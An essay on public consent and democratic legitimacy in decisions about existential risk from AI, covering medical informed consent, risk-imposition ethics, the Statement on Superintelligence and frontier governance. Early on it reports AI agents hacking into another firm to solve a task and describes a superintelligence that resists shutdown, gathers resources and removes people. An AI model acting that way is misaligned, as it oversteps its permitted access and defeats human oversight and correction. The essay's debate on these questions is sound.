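# Public consent and democratic legitimacy in decisions about existential risk from AI

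## Who decides about AI risk today, and what consent and legitimacy mean

Public consent to existential risk from AI is a question for political philosophy, medical ethics and technology policy. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some people who build the most capable AI systems think their work carries such a risk, and nearly everyone who would bear it has had no part in the work. Some conclude that nobody may run the risk without humanity's informed agreement. Others reply that societies do not vote on inventions, and that stopping an invention also imposes something on the public. Judging either view requires knowing who makes the decisions now and what "consent" and "legitimacy" mean.

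### Why some people expect a catastrophe, and how likely they think it is

The main worry is loss of control. Companies and governments are handing more tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and an agent may pursue its goal by dangerous or illegal means. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), some 700 agents inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked into another firm that summer to solve a problem. The fear is that a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental tasks, would behave the same way. If its makers specified its goal badly, it might gather resources, resist shutdown and in the worst case remove the people in its way. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and publicly warned of this kind of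 danger. Evan Hubinger, whose job there is to make AI systems act in line with human values, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

Estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, with a quarter of answers at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a different event, a catastrophe caused directly by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Insider.gr's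 *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians for the period to 2100: 5% among AI experts and 2.4% among "superforecasters", people with practice in making forecasts and having them scored. Extinction would count as such an event, so a consistent forecaster cannot rate it as more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' median for 2100 is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

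Other people reject the numbers, the scenario or both. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that a claim is scientific only if evidence could disprove it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted one common scenario, an engineered plague, because so many exact steps would have to go right. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the percentages. She is right that there are no past human extinctions to count, but the same lack of data means that a very low estimate is no better supported than a high one.

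Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also declines to give a figure. In a September 2026 CNN interview, described in International Business Times' *(VIDEO) Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but said that a single percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". In his view, the chance is very low if companies and governments choose well, but could be above Hubinger's figure if they choose badly. If so, the people who make those choices set the size of the risk for everyone else.

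### Who makes the choices now

Decisions about AI risk are mostly made by frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI models. They choose how safe a model must be before they train or release it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of building one, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic chose both the standard and January as the month to resume. Outsiders may think the standard is too low. The blogger thezvi, who has no say in it, calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

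Anthropic has also promised to let independent evaluators in. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei compared them to food inspectors. The comparison is a bit generous, because food inspectors enforce rules that a public authority wrote, while these evaluators, by Amodei's own description, check whether a company follows the practices it has committed to.

Governments regulate parts of the process. In the United States, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An executive order that President Trump signed that June invites companies, without obliging them, to let federal officials examine their most advanced models as much as 30 days ahead of release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models,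 as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the testing framework by the start of August but had not published it in September. Neither officials nor companies have to disclose the results of a review or whether a company took part, so citizens had no way to find out what standard a new model had met.

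The US government can compel AI developers to restrict access to their models. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both, so the Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a case of a government restricting a release. The median expert on its panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a release on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists expected the first such restriction to use powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, in effect from August 2026. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have also passed laws on frontier models. In September 2026 California added a register of AI auditors and a scheme for independent organisations to verify compliance.

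No federal official currently has to approve the training of a model more dangerous than the last. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or even the internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast by CBS News on 16 November 2025, Anderson Cooper remarked to Amodei that nobody had voted on so large a change. Amodei agreed, and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make these decisions. "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Cooper asked, referring to the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, in the version printed in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025). A clip circulated on X in late November 2026, and a commentator at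 Townhall, a conservative American site, wrongly dated the interview to that month. Cooper also interviewed Amodei for CNN in September 2026, in a separate conversation. Amodei told CBS News that same September that he would accept some kind of joint governance by a combination of elected governments, since a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

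Less than four weeks before the 60 Minutes broadcast, a group of public figures had asked for a rule that would take the decision away from the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, organised their Statement on Superintelligence and launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its full text calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's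 *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Both conditions must be met, so even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe, the signatories would still want the prohibition kept until the public agreed too. But they did not say whose buy-in was needed, how large a majority would count or how people should be asked. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now dated March 2026, quotes its co-founder Anthony Aguirre saying that no developer had asked humanity whether this was OK and that "We did", but the institute had polled only Americans.

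No government was about to adopt the text. White House officials had recently dismissed existential risk and accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A later bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, sets a different condition for ending its pause on advanced development. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the pause would last until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and this condition does not require public agreement.

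### What informed consent requires

Informed consent is a stricter idea than "buy-in", and medicine has worked it out in the most detail. It is the permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, having heard and understood what matters to the choice. The five elements of informed consent are easiest to see when a surgeon proposes an operation.

- Disclosure: the surgeon tells the patient what the operation involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are.
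- Understanding: the patient takes this in. A signature on a form that the patient could not follow fails here.
- Voluntariness: nobody forces, threatens or manipulates the patient into agreeing.
- Competence: the patient is able to make a decision of this kind, as someone in delirium is not.
- Authorisation: the patient actually says yes, and says it to this operation. Knowing that the surgeon is about to operate, and not objecting, falls short of permission.

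Philosophers disagree about how much understanding the second element requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses a patient who received a simple, fair explanation but failed to understand it through her own neglect. Some writers hold that a real opportunity to understand is enough, while others say that a doctor who notices the mistake has to explain again. The disagreement matters for AI because company heads have already warned in public that their products might be catastrophic. Those warnings go some way towards informing people if opportunity is enough, but they have done very little if people must actually understand them, because most people never took them in.

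According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors may not carry out a substantial intervention on a competent adult without that person's consent, even when they recommend it and other people would benefit. One layperson can therefore veto the judgement of many experts. Plato would have thought this absurd, because he held that the sick should go to the physician and that those who want to be governed should go to someone able to govern. The rule has an exception when refusal would put other people in severe danger.

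That veto does not carry over easily to a risk that everyone shares, because among more than eight billion people some will always refuse and others will always want to go ahead. Groups therefore rely on collective consent, in which they decide by a rule such as a majority vote and the decision binds the members who disagreed. This protects a dissenter much less than the veto protects a patient, since the group can expose her to the risk even though she refused. The definition of collective consent does not settle whether she has a moral claim against that exposure, which is a question about the ethics of risk.

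### Legitimacy, and the belief in it

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others. A decision-maker can have that right and choose badly, or lack it and choose well. Take another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A competent adult refuses a safe operation that would prevent a moderate disability, because he has misunderstood the medical facts, and there is no time to convince him of his mistake. Suppose the surgeon straps him to the bed and operates. The surgeon has picked the better treatment and had no right to impose it, so the decision is correct but illegitimate. (Some philosophers would allow it, on the ground that a refusal based on a plain error is not a fully voluntary one. Medical practice forbids it.)

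Suppose a surgeon operates without a patient's consent but tells the family and the nurses that the patient agreed, and they all approve. Their approval increases perceived legitimacy, the degree to which people believe that a decision-maker has the right to decide, but it doesn't make the decision any more legitimate. Surveys can measure that belief, but they can't establish the right. If a poll found that most people were content to leave AI to the companies, that wouldn't settle whether the companies were entitled to decide, particularly if respondents had heard that there was no risk.

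The commentator at Townhall uses the same distinction to object to Cooper's question, and argues that a vote can supply legitimacy without competence, while an economy runs on competence. On this view, nobody should have elected Amodei or Altman, who answer to the free market and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build. The point about competence seems right, since winning an election would not have made either man a better judge of whether a model is safe. The appeal to the market is much weaker. Customers can punish a company for a bad product, but people who have never bought one bear the same risk of extinction, and no customers would be left afterward to punish the company. The commentator also reserves democracy for deciding who holds power "and how far that power reaches", and permission to build a superintelligence looks like a decision about how far power reaches.

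### Taking the risk and restricting people

Two kinds of decision may need consent. The first is the decision to take the risk, as when a company trains a model that might lead to catastrophe or a government allows it to. This is risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The second is the decision to restrict people to reduce the risk, by banning a line of research, limiting access to a model or ordering a shutdown.

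Restricting AI would also harm people if the optimists are right about its benefits. Amodei told CBS News that he opposes a complete ban on superintelligence partly because people would never get the medical cures, and partly because other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build it anyway. On a smaller scale, the June 2026 directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cut off foreign nationals, who cannot vote in American federal elections, from tools they had been free to use. By contrast, Anthropic's delay of its own training run restricted nobody else and hardly needed anyone's permission. Starting the run in January means taking the risk, and the company will make that decision alone too.

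The Statement on Superintelligence calls for public buy-in before the prohibition on developing superintelligence is lifted, but not before it is imposed. Medical practice gives this asymmetry some support, since a patient's refusal usually stands even when he lacks the information he would need to give valid consent. But a patient who refuses an operation decides only about his own body, while a public that refuses superintelligence also decides for researchers who want to build it and sick people who hope it will produce a cure.

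## Whether people must agree before they are exposed to the risk

People who think that AI developers need public consent start from a principle familiar from medicine, that whoever bears a risk should decide whether to take it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Imposing a serious risk of death on other people without their consent is wrong, unless a special justification applies.
2. Building advanced AI imposes a serious risk of death on everyone.
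3. Most people have not consented, because nobody has asked them.
4. No special justification applies.

If all four premises are true, building advanced AI is wrong until people agree to it. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise, and critics have attacked each of them.

### The taxi driver who asks

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) introduces the problem with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Anyone sane would say no. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, then compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5.

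Häggström sees three differences between the driver and Altman. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. Both the possible benefit and the possible loss are vastly greater with AI. The driver also asked for the passenger's consent, whereas Altman has not asked the public for theirs. Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver.

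He seems right about the missing probability and the missing question, but the stakes are less clear. Each person would lose their life in either case but might gain much more from AI than five minutes, so the AI gamble could be the better one for an individual. But unlike a taxi crash, extinction would leave no one else to carry on.

### Why drivers need no permission

People routinely put each other at risk without asking. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the examples of a commuter whose brakes might fail and an electrical appliance that might start a fire. If people needed permission from everyone they endangered, they could not carry on ordinary life, either outside or at home.

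Philosophers have known about this problem since at least 1985, when Samuel Scheffler discussed it in "The Role of Consent in the Legitimation of Risky Activity". In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) cites Scheffler among the writers who saw that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, and that it is hard to say how to qualify the right.

Steigleder's own answer starts from two principles. Everyone has a right not to be exposed by others to relevant harm without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk. Which right prevails depends on the risk. Someone with a bad cold may well infect other people, but she doesn't have to isolate herself strictly, because the harm is moderate compared with the burden of doing so. A driver could do much greater harm by killing a pedestrian. Steigleder still permits driving,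 because a careful driver who follows the traffic rules can keep the risk under control, and a ban would restrict drivers too much.

He reverses this default for risks that could harm a great many people at once. Imposing such a risk, he argues, is wrong without a sufficient reason, even if the risk looks controllable. He names three sufficient reasons: the people at risk have explicitly agreed, voluntarily and with the relevant information; a more important right takes priority in the circumstances; or the risk has what he calls "normative inevitability". A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control could kill everyone. Its makers cannot yet show that they would control it as a careful driver controls a car, so the comparison with driving does little to support the companies.

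Endörfer asks what society owes to people who are severely harmed by risky but very useful activities. His question suggests another difference between extinction and harms such as road accidents. Somebody can at least compensate a road accident victim or her family, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

Steigleder's rule seems too strict in some cases. A dam above a city could kill thousands, and governments build dams without the explicit agreement of everyone downstream. He would have to justify the dam by one of his other reasons, perhaps the residents' more important claim to water or flood protection. But the rule is meant to require such a justification from anyone who creates a catastrophic risk, and the fact that life is already dangerous isn't enough.

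### Whether the risk from AI is serious

Some risks are too small to need anyone's permission. Häggström wouldn't object to a taxi manoeuvre with one chance in 10³⁰ of a fatal crash. He finds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction harder to judge. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He doesn't treat the figure as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses. He leaves the highest acceptable probability, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the Faust parameter, to individual judgement.

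Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far above one in a million. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Amodei, who now declines to give a figure, put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023, according to Häggström. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer warned that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence (reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

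Others think the scenario is science fiction. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* proposes replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" to see how much more plausible the claim becomes. This isn't a very good test, because an AI that can design a universal vaccine can probably also help someone design a virus, and evidence that a technology could do great good is not evidence that it is safe. The same article calls for independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems, so even this sceptic would not leave the matter to the companies.

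Something can still be a risk when nobody can reliably estimate its probability. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists several technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and an unwanted event that may or may not occur. Steigleder also counts a realistic possibility of harm as a risk when nobody can put a number on it. In his example, Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table, and neither knows whether it is loaded. Smith aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger, but nothing happens because the magazine is empty. Although Jones was never in danger, Smith should not have done it, because a reasonable person would have assumed that the gun might be loaded.

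Something similar happened on a planetary scale in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most of them thought it probably wouldn't, and three looked into it more closely. Their report found ignition very unlikely, but its last sentence called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the first detonation, the Trinity test. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but Häggström's point is that the people in charge did not know this at the time.

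Häggström's evidence is slightly weaker than it looks. His reference list dates the report to 1946, after the Trinity test, so its last sentence can't be a warning that officials ignored. But the sentence does suggest that the physicists had not removed every doubt, and a small group had still taken the risk on behalf of everyone alive. Trinity shows that people have taken such a risk before, but it doesn't give anyone permission to do so again.

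Häggström sees a parallel with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but added that fully characterising the risks would take further research. OpenAI has since released GPT-5, and no global catastrophe has followed either release. This doesn't show that the decisions to release them were reasonable, just as the empty magazine doesn't excuse Smith. Repeated safe releases are some evidence that models of that kind are safe, but much weaker evidence about a far more capable model.

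Häggström therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, who should have to show before release that the risk is small. This is plainly right in the pistol case, since it would be absurd to make Jones prove that the gun is loaded. The principle needs some limit, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe and demand proof that it won't happen. But many of the warnings about AI come from the people building it. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* stresses that leading figures at AI companies have said in public that their technology might kill everyone on Earth. That makes it hard for them to call the demand for proof unreasonable.

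### Whether people have already agreed

Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the dangers of technology, complaining that six people are "determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". The number six is rhetorical, but no company or government has held a global vote on AI. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who once talked about letting people elect representatives to a new governance board because, if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. Anthropic once asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles for its model Claude, but did not ask them whether to build it.

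Using an AI product doesn't amount to consenting to the risk, though defenders of the companies can argue that it does. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, and probably not all of them object to AI. But someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe hasn't authorised OpenAI to build a superintelligence. A doctor can welcome an AI tool that reads scans and still oppose a machine that outperforms humans at everything. Many users know little about the risk, so their use can't be informed consent to it, and some use AI mainly because they fear falling behind colleagues who do.

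The objection also leaves out people who don't use the product. The 900 million users are about a ninth of humanity, and the rest can't avoid the risk by refusing to open an account, so the product's popularity can't show that everyone accepts the risk.

A broader version of this defence appeals to markets. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* argues that markets and civil society let individuals and communities decide for themselves, even though their decisions will differ. The Townhall commentator calls the free market a different form of democracy and concludes that people are already driving AI democratically, even if their actions often contradict their stated opinions.

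Extinction would affect everyone, so people can't decide individually whether to accept the risk, as they can decide which chatbot to use or whether to use one at all. One town can't choose superintelligence while the next town opts out. Somebody has to make a single decision for everyone, and at the moment AI companies are making it.

### The best case for private innovation

Defenders of private innovation can argue that it is a mistake to ask for majority consent at all. This is a better argument than claiming that people's purchases imply consent. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, describes a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If residents vote on everything that anyone builds, the mosque will probably never be built, because most voters consider Islam a false religion. Liberal democracies therefore limit what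 a majority can decide. Masley says that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily. Even if most of the others hate chatbots, that gives them no right to take the product away.

Voters may also be bad judges of inventions. The Townhall commentator thinks that fear tends to outweigh everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. Most people can't picture a useful product before it exists, but they can easily picture losing their jobs to it. A private inventor can try something that most people consider pointless and find out whether anyone wants it. Fear can also lead to bad laws, and New Humanist warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms.

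This is a powerful argument against putting every product to a vote. But the mosque example works because a mosque doesn't endanger the Catholics. Masley makes this distinction himself, saying that citizens never signed up for existential risks from AI. He also thinks that ordinary people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons. As for fearful voters, the Townhall commentator gives no example of a country that stagnated because of how its people voted. Even if voters are too cautious, they could refuse to build superintelligence and still welcome other inventions, and a later public could reverse the refusal.

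Critics of the companies still have to say at what point AI becomes dangerous enough to require consent. If every new chatbot counts as a step towards superintelligence, then the exception for existential risk covers the whole industry, and a hostile majority could block ordinary products. A workable demand for consent would have to apply only above some level of capability or risk, and people will disagree about the level.

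### Whether the lives AI might save justify the risk

Someone who accepts everything so far could still argue that AI has a special justification because it will save lives. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths a form of murder (quoted in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*). The Persuasion article makes the more careful case that AI might help against pandemics, asteroid strikes or runaway climate change, so hampering it might deprive humanity of tools it needs to survive.

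The legal scholar Katharina Pistor (2024) objects to this way of counting. She writes that when the technology industry fought a bill to regulate AI, the industry's supporters once again treated lost opportunities as worse than any damage AI might do to people's ability to control their own destinies. She has a point about the pattern, but the deaths of people waiting for a cure are a real loss, and anyone who argues for consent has to address them.

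About 60 million people die each year from all causes. For a rough calculation, suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths and that a pause would delay its arrival by a year. The pause would then result in 60 million deaths. With eight billion people alive, it would save as many lives in expectation if it reduced the probability of extinction by 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion). That is a modest reduction if the risk is anywhere near 5 or 10%. The case for a pause therefore depends mainly on whether it would make AI safer. A year's delay could easily be worth it if researchers learned how to control superintelligence in that time, but if nobody learned anything, it would only lead to more deaths.

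A favourable calculation would not make consent unnecessary. A dying patient may reasonably take a drug with a 10% chance of killing her, but she may not put it in the town's water supply, even if other dying people would also benefit. Steigleder's theory includes the same limit, since it rules out sacrificing one person even for many others. People who think the benefits of AI are enormous should expect the public to be tempted by them, and can openly ask the public whether it would accept the risk in return for them.

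### Whether a rival would build it anyway

Companies can also argue that stopping would achieve nothing, because someone else would build the same thing. Häggström lists this among four likely reasons why leaders of frontier companies continue despite knowing the risk. The others are the belief that humanity needs their company to get there first, a culture of "we can handle it", and commercial pressure. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible".

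A careful company might even increase the total risk by stopping if a less careful rival would then take the lead. This is the best version of the objection, and it can't be dismissed on principle. But it depends on two factual claims, that the rival won't stop and that the company is safer than the rival, and each company has a motive to believe both.

The companies' history gives some reason for suspicion. In Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI then distrusted OpenAI. Each new company gave the existing ones another rival to worry about. Häggström compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He adds that explaining why people behave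 this way doesn't excuse them.

Steigleder compares a surgeon with an employer. A surgeon may perform a very risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die, because the surgeon didn't create that predicament. An employer who could make a factory safer may not expose workers to dangerous chemicals just because they are desperate enough to accept them. Frontier companies are more like the employer, because they helped create the race they now say leaves them no choice.

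Companies didn't create all of the competition, since governments compete too. Häggström thinks the "but China" argument overlooks that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is true, but a government could race without wanting a catastrophe if it considered the risk small or feared losing the race more. Häggström expects that telling companies to stop won't be enough, and calls for fierce American regulation followed by binding international agreements.

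Belief in inevitability can also become self-fulfilling. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan treats inevitability as a story that technology "prophets" promote. In a passage that appears in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he argues that once people accept that story, they stop asking whether anyone should build the technology at all.

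### Democratic consent in place of medical consent

None of the objections succeeds in general, though the appeal to a more reckless rival could succeed in a particular case. But Häggström does not conclude that Altman needs individual consent from all eight billion people. The closest comparison he finds in the literature is geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, which would also affect nearly everyone. Informed consent is poorly suited to such projects, because giving everyone a veto would stop them and anything less would leave some people unable to opt out.

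He still thinks that companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would require countries to hold elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

Democracies already handle other shared dangers by collective consent, though uneasily. In *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, MacLean (1986) drew on Scheffler's essay when he asked how regulators can justify their decisions. An agency has to decide which levels and kinds of risk are acceptable when opinion is divided, yet its authority is supposed to come from the consent of the governed. That consent is indirect at best, since voters elect the legislature that sets up the agency. Frontier AI in the United States lacks even this indirect consent, because no federal official has to approve the training of a more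 dangerous model.

Häggström bases his call for democratic consent on more than the danger of death. Even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, he expects AI to wreak havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society, and he thinks imposing these changes without asking people would be unjust.

### Whether a democracy should first decide to build AGI

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal make that wider concern into a separate argument in *AGI and Democracy* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a computer system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They complain that public debate has focused on guardrails, the rules for developing AI safely, and has skipped the question of whether people want AGI.

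They argue that the public should decide whether to build AGI at all. In a democracy, they reason, the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, and AGI could disrupt their economy, politics and communities more than any earlier invention. They see its arrival as a choice, because human cloning showed that societies can slow or stop a technology. A few people at a few companies are now making that choice, they say, and a company's board cannot represent everyone whose life would change.

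Lazar and Pascal's argument does not depend on AI posing a risk of death, so it would be unaffected if the risk of extinction were zero. The four-premise argument would fail in that case, because building AI would no longer impose a serious risk of death on anyone.

Lazar and Pascal also explain how a perfectly obedient AGI could end democracy. If it were better than most humans at cognitive tasks, it would probably be better at governing too. People would first let it carry out rules, then choose which problems to tackle, and finally set society's priorities. Citizens would hand over power because the AGI governed well, so it would not have to seize it. Keeping a human supervisor might not prevent this. Lazar and Pascal say that decades of work on automation show that people perform badly when they have to oversee a machine and step in at critical moments.

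Defenders of private innovation have a stronger reply to this argument than to the extinction argument. Electricity and the internet also transformed society, and nobody voted on whether to invent them. If AGI posed no danger to life, a democracy could leave its inventors alone and regulate its use, for instance by forbidding officials to delegate certain decisions to it. Lazar and Pascal have to answer that the temptation to delegate would be too strong for such laws to hold. They don't prove this prediction, but if it is even fairly likely, there is a case for deciding before AGI exists, because a public that had already given up control might not be able to vote to get it back.

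Another reply is that elected governments could have stopped the companies and have chosen not to. The Townhall commentator approves of how the American founders filtered public opinion through representatives and made large, divisive changes extremely difficult to pass. Silence from such a legislature might look like permission, but the founders' obstacles apply only to lawmakers. A company that trains an AGI could change the country more than almost any statute without needing a majority in either chamber. Someone who values the founders' caution about large changes has reason to want some of it applied to AGI.

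In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he has constantly stressed the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replied that any such process would start with deciding whether to build the technology, and that surely no country's public would choose a machine designed to replace its own labour. Lazar and Pascal leave open whether a public would agree, and discuss how one that did could develop AGI democratically. They think it would probably need a well-funded public alternative to the private companies, because investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will otherwise set the agenda.

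## Whose agreement counts, and by what rule

For the public to decide about dangerous AI, we need to know who gets a say and how to settle disagreements. Medical consent is no guide to either, because a patient decides alone about her own body. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that informed consent fails for groups because nobody can identify the affected people precisely, each of them would hold a veto, and people would be asked to accept a ready-made proposal when they should help shape it and its alternatives.

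Identifying the affected people is easier for extinction than for an engineering project, since extinction would affect everyone. But the complaint Hansson considers most important, about ready-made proposals, applies fully to AI. A company that asks the public to approve a model it has already trained has made most of the choices itself, including whether to train the model and how fast to go. Simple arithmetic shows how serious the veto problem is.

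### Why unanimity is out of reach

If each person agrees to a risk with probability 0.9999, independently of everyone else, the chance that n people all agree is 0.9999ⁿ. This is about 90% for 1,000 people, 37% for 10,000, and less than 1% for 50,000. Among eight billion people, about 800,000 would refuse on average, and the chance that nobody refused would be less than 1 in 10^347,000. For unanimity to have a 50% chance, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

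Real opinions aren't independent, because people listen to their families, churches and governments. This influence could make unanimity much more likely in a close community. It can't produce unanimity across all of humanity, because a single refusal prevents it and the people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence have already refused.

A veto can also block a restriction. If building superintelligence and banning it both needed everyone's agreement, a single opponent could prevent the building and a single researcher could prevent the ban. One of the two will happen anyway, so a unanimity rule favours the default, which at the moment is that companies may build unless somebody stops them.

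### Explicit, implied and hypothetical consent

Consent might not require everyone to agree. *Consenting to Geoengineering*, by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, compares three models of consent to projects that would change the global climate.

Explicit consent requires people to say yes. Wong notes that approving an institution isn't enough, because a legitimate institution can still make an illegitimate decision. For AI, people would have to agree separately to each dangerous training run. Even if someone could ask them all, he sees no clear way to inform them about a danger that scientists don't understand, or to make their agreement voluntary when nobody can opt out. The inability to opt out seems the more serious problem, because people can consent to an unknown risk if they are told that it is unknown. Volunteers in drug trials do this, but they can also leave the trial.

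The implied consent approach infers consent from what people do in a similar situation. It reasons that if they already accept a technology that is about as risky, they have indirectly accepted the new one. Their purchases might also reveal how much risk they tolerate, though using a chatbot is poor evidence of consent to superintelligence. Wong objects that the comparison needs an objective measure of risk, which is hard to find when nobody knows the probabilities. It also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and apply to politics as well as shopping. Worse, the approach would let experts infer everyone's consent without asking anyone.

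It is hard to find a risk comparable to AI's. Most people accept cars and aeroplanes, but these can't kill everyone. Nuclear arsenals might come closer, but the governments that built them didn't hold a global vote either, so the fact that people live with them shows very little about whether they consented.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions, such as being fully rational. It is the easiest model to apply because nobody has to collect answers. A company could reason that any rational person would accept a small risk of extinction in return for an end to disease. But Wong points out that nobody has actually agreed, so it is unclear where the authority comes from. If it comes from the values built into the thought experiment, one could appeal to those values directly and leave consent out.

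People also disagree about those values. A person's Faust parameter is the highest chance of extinction they would accept to get advanced AI. Two perfectly rational people can have different Faust parameters because one is dying and the other has small children, so "the rational person" can't give a single answer for both of them.

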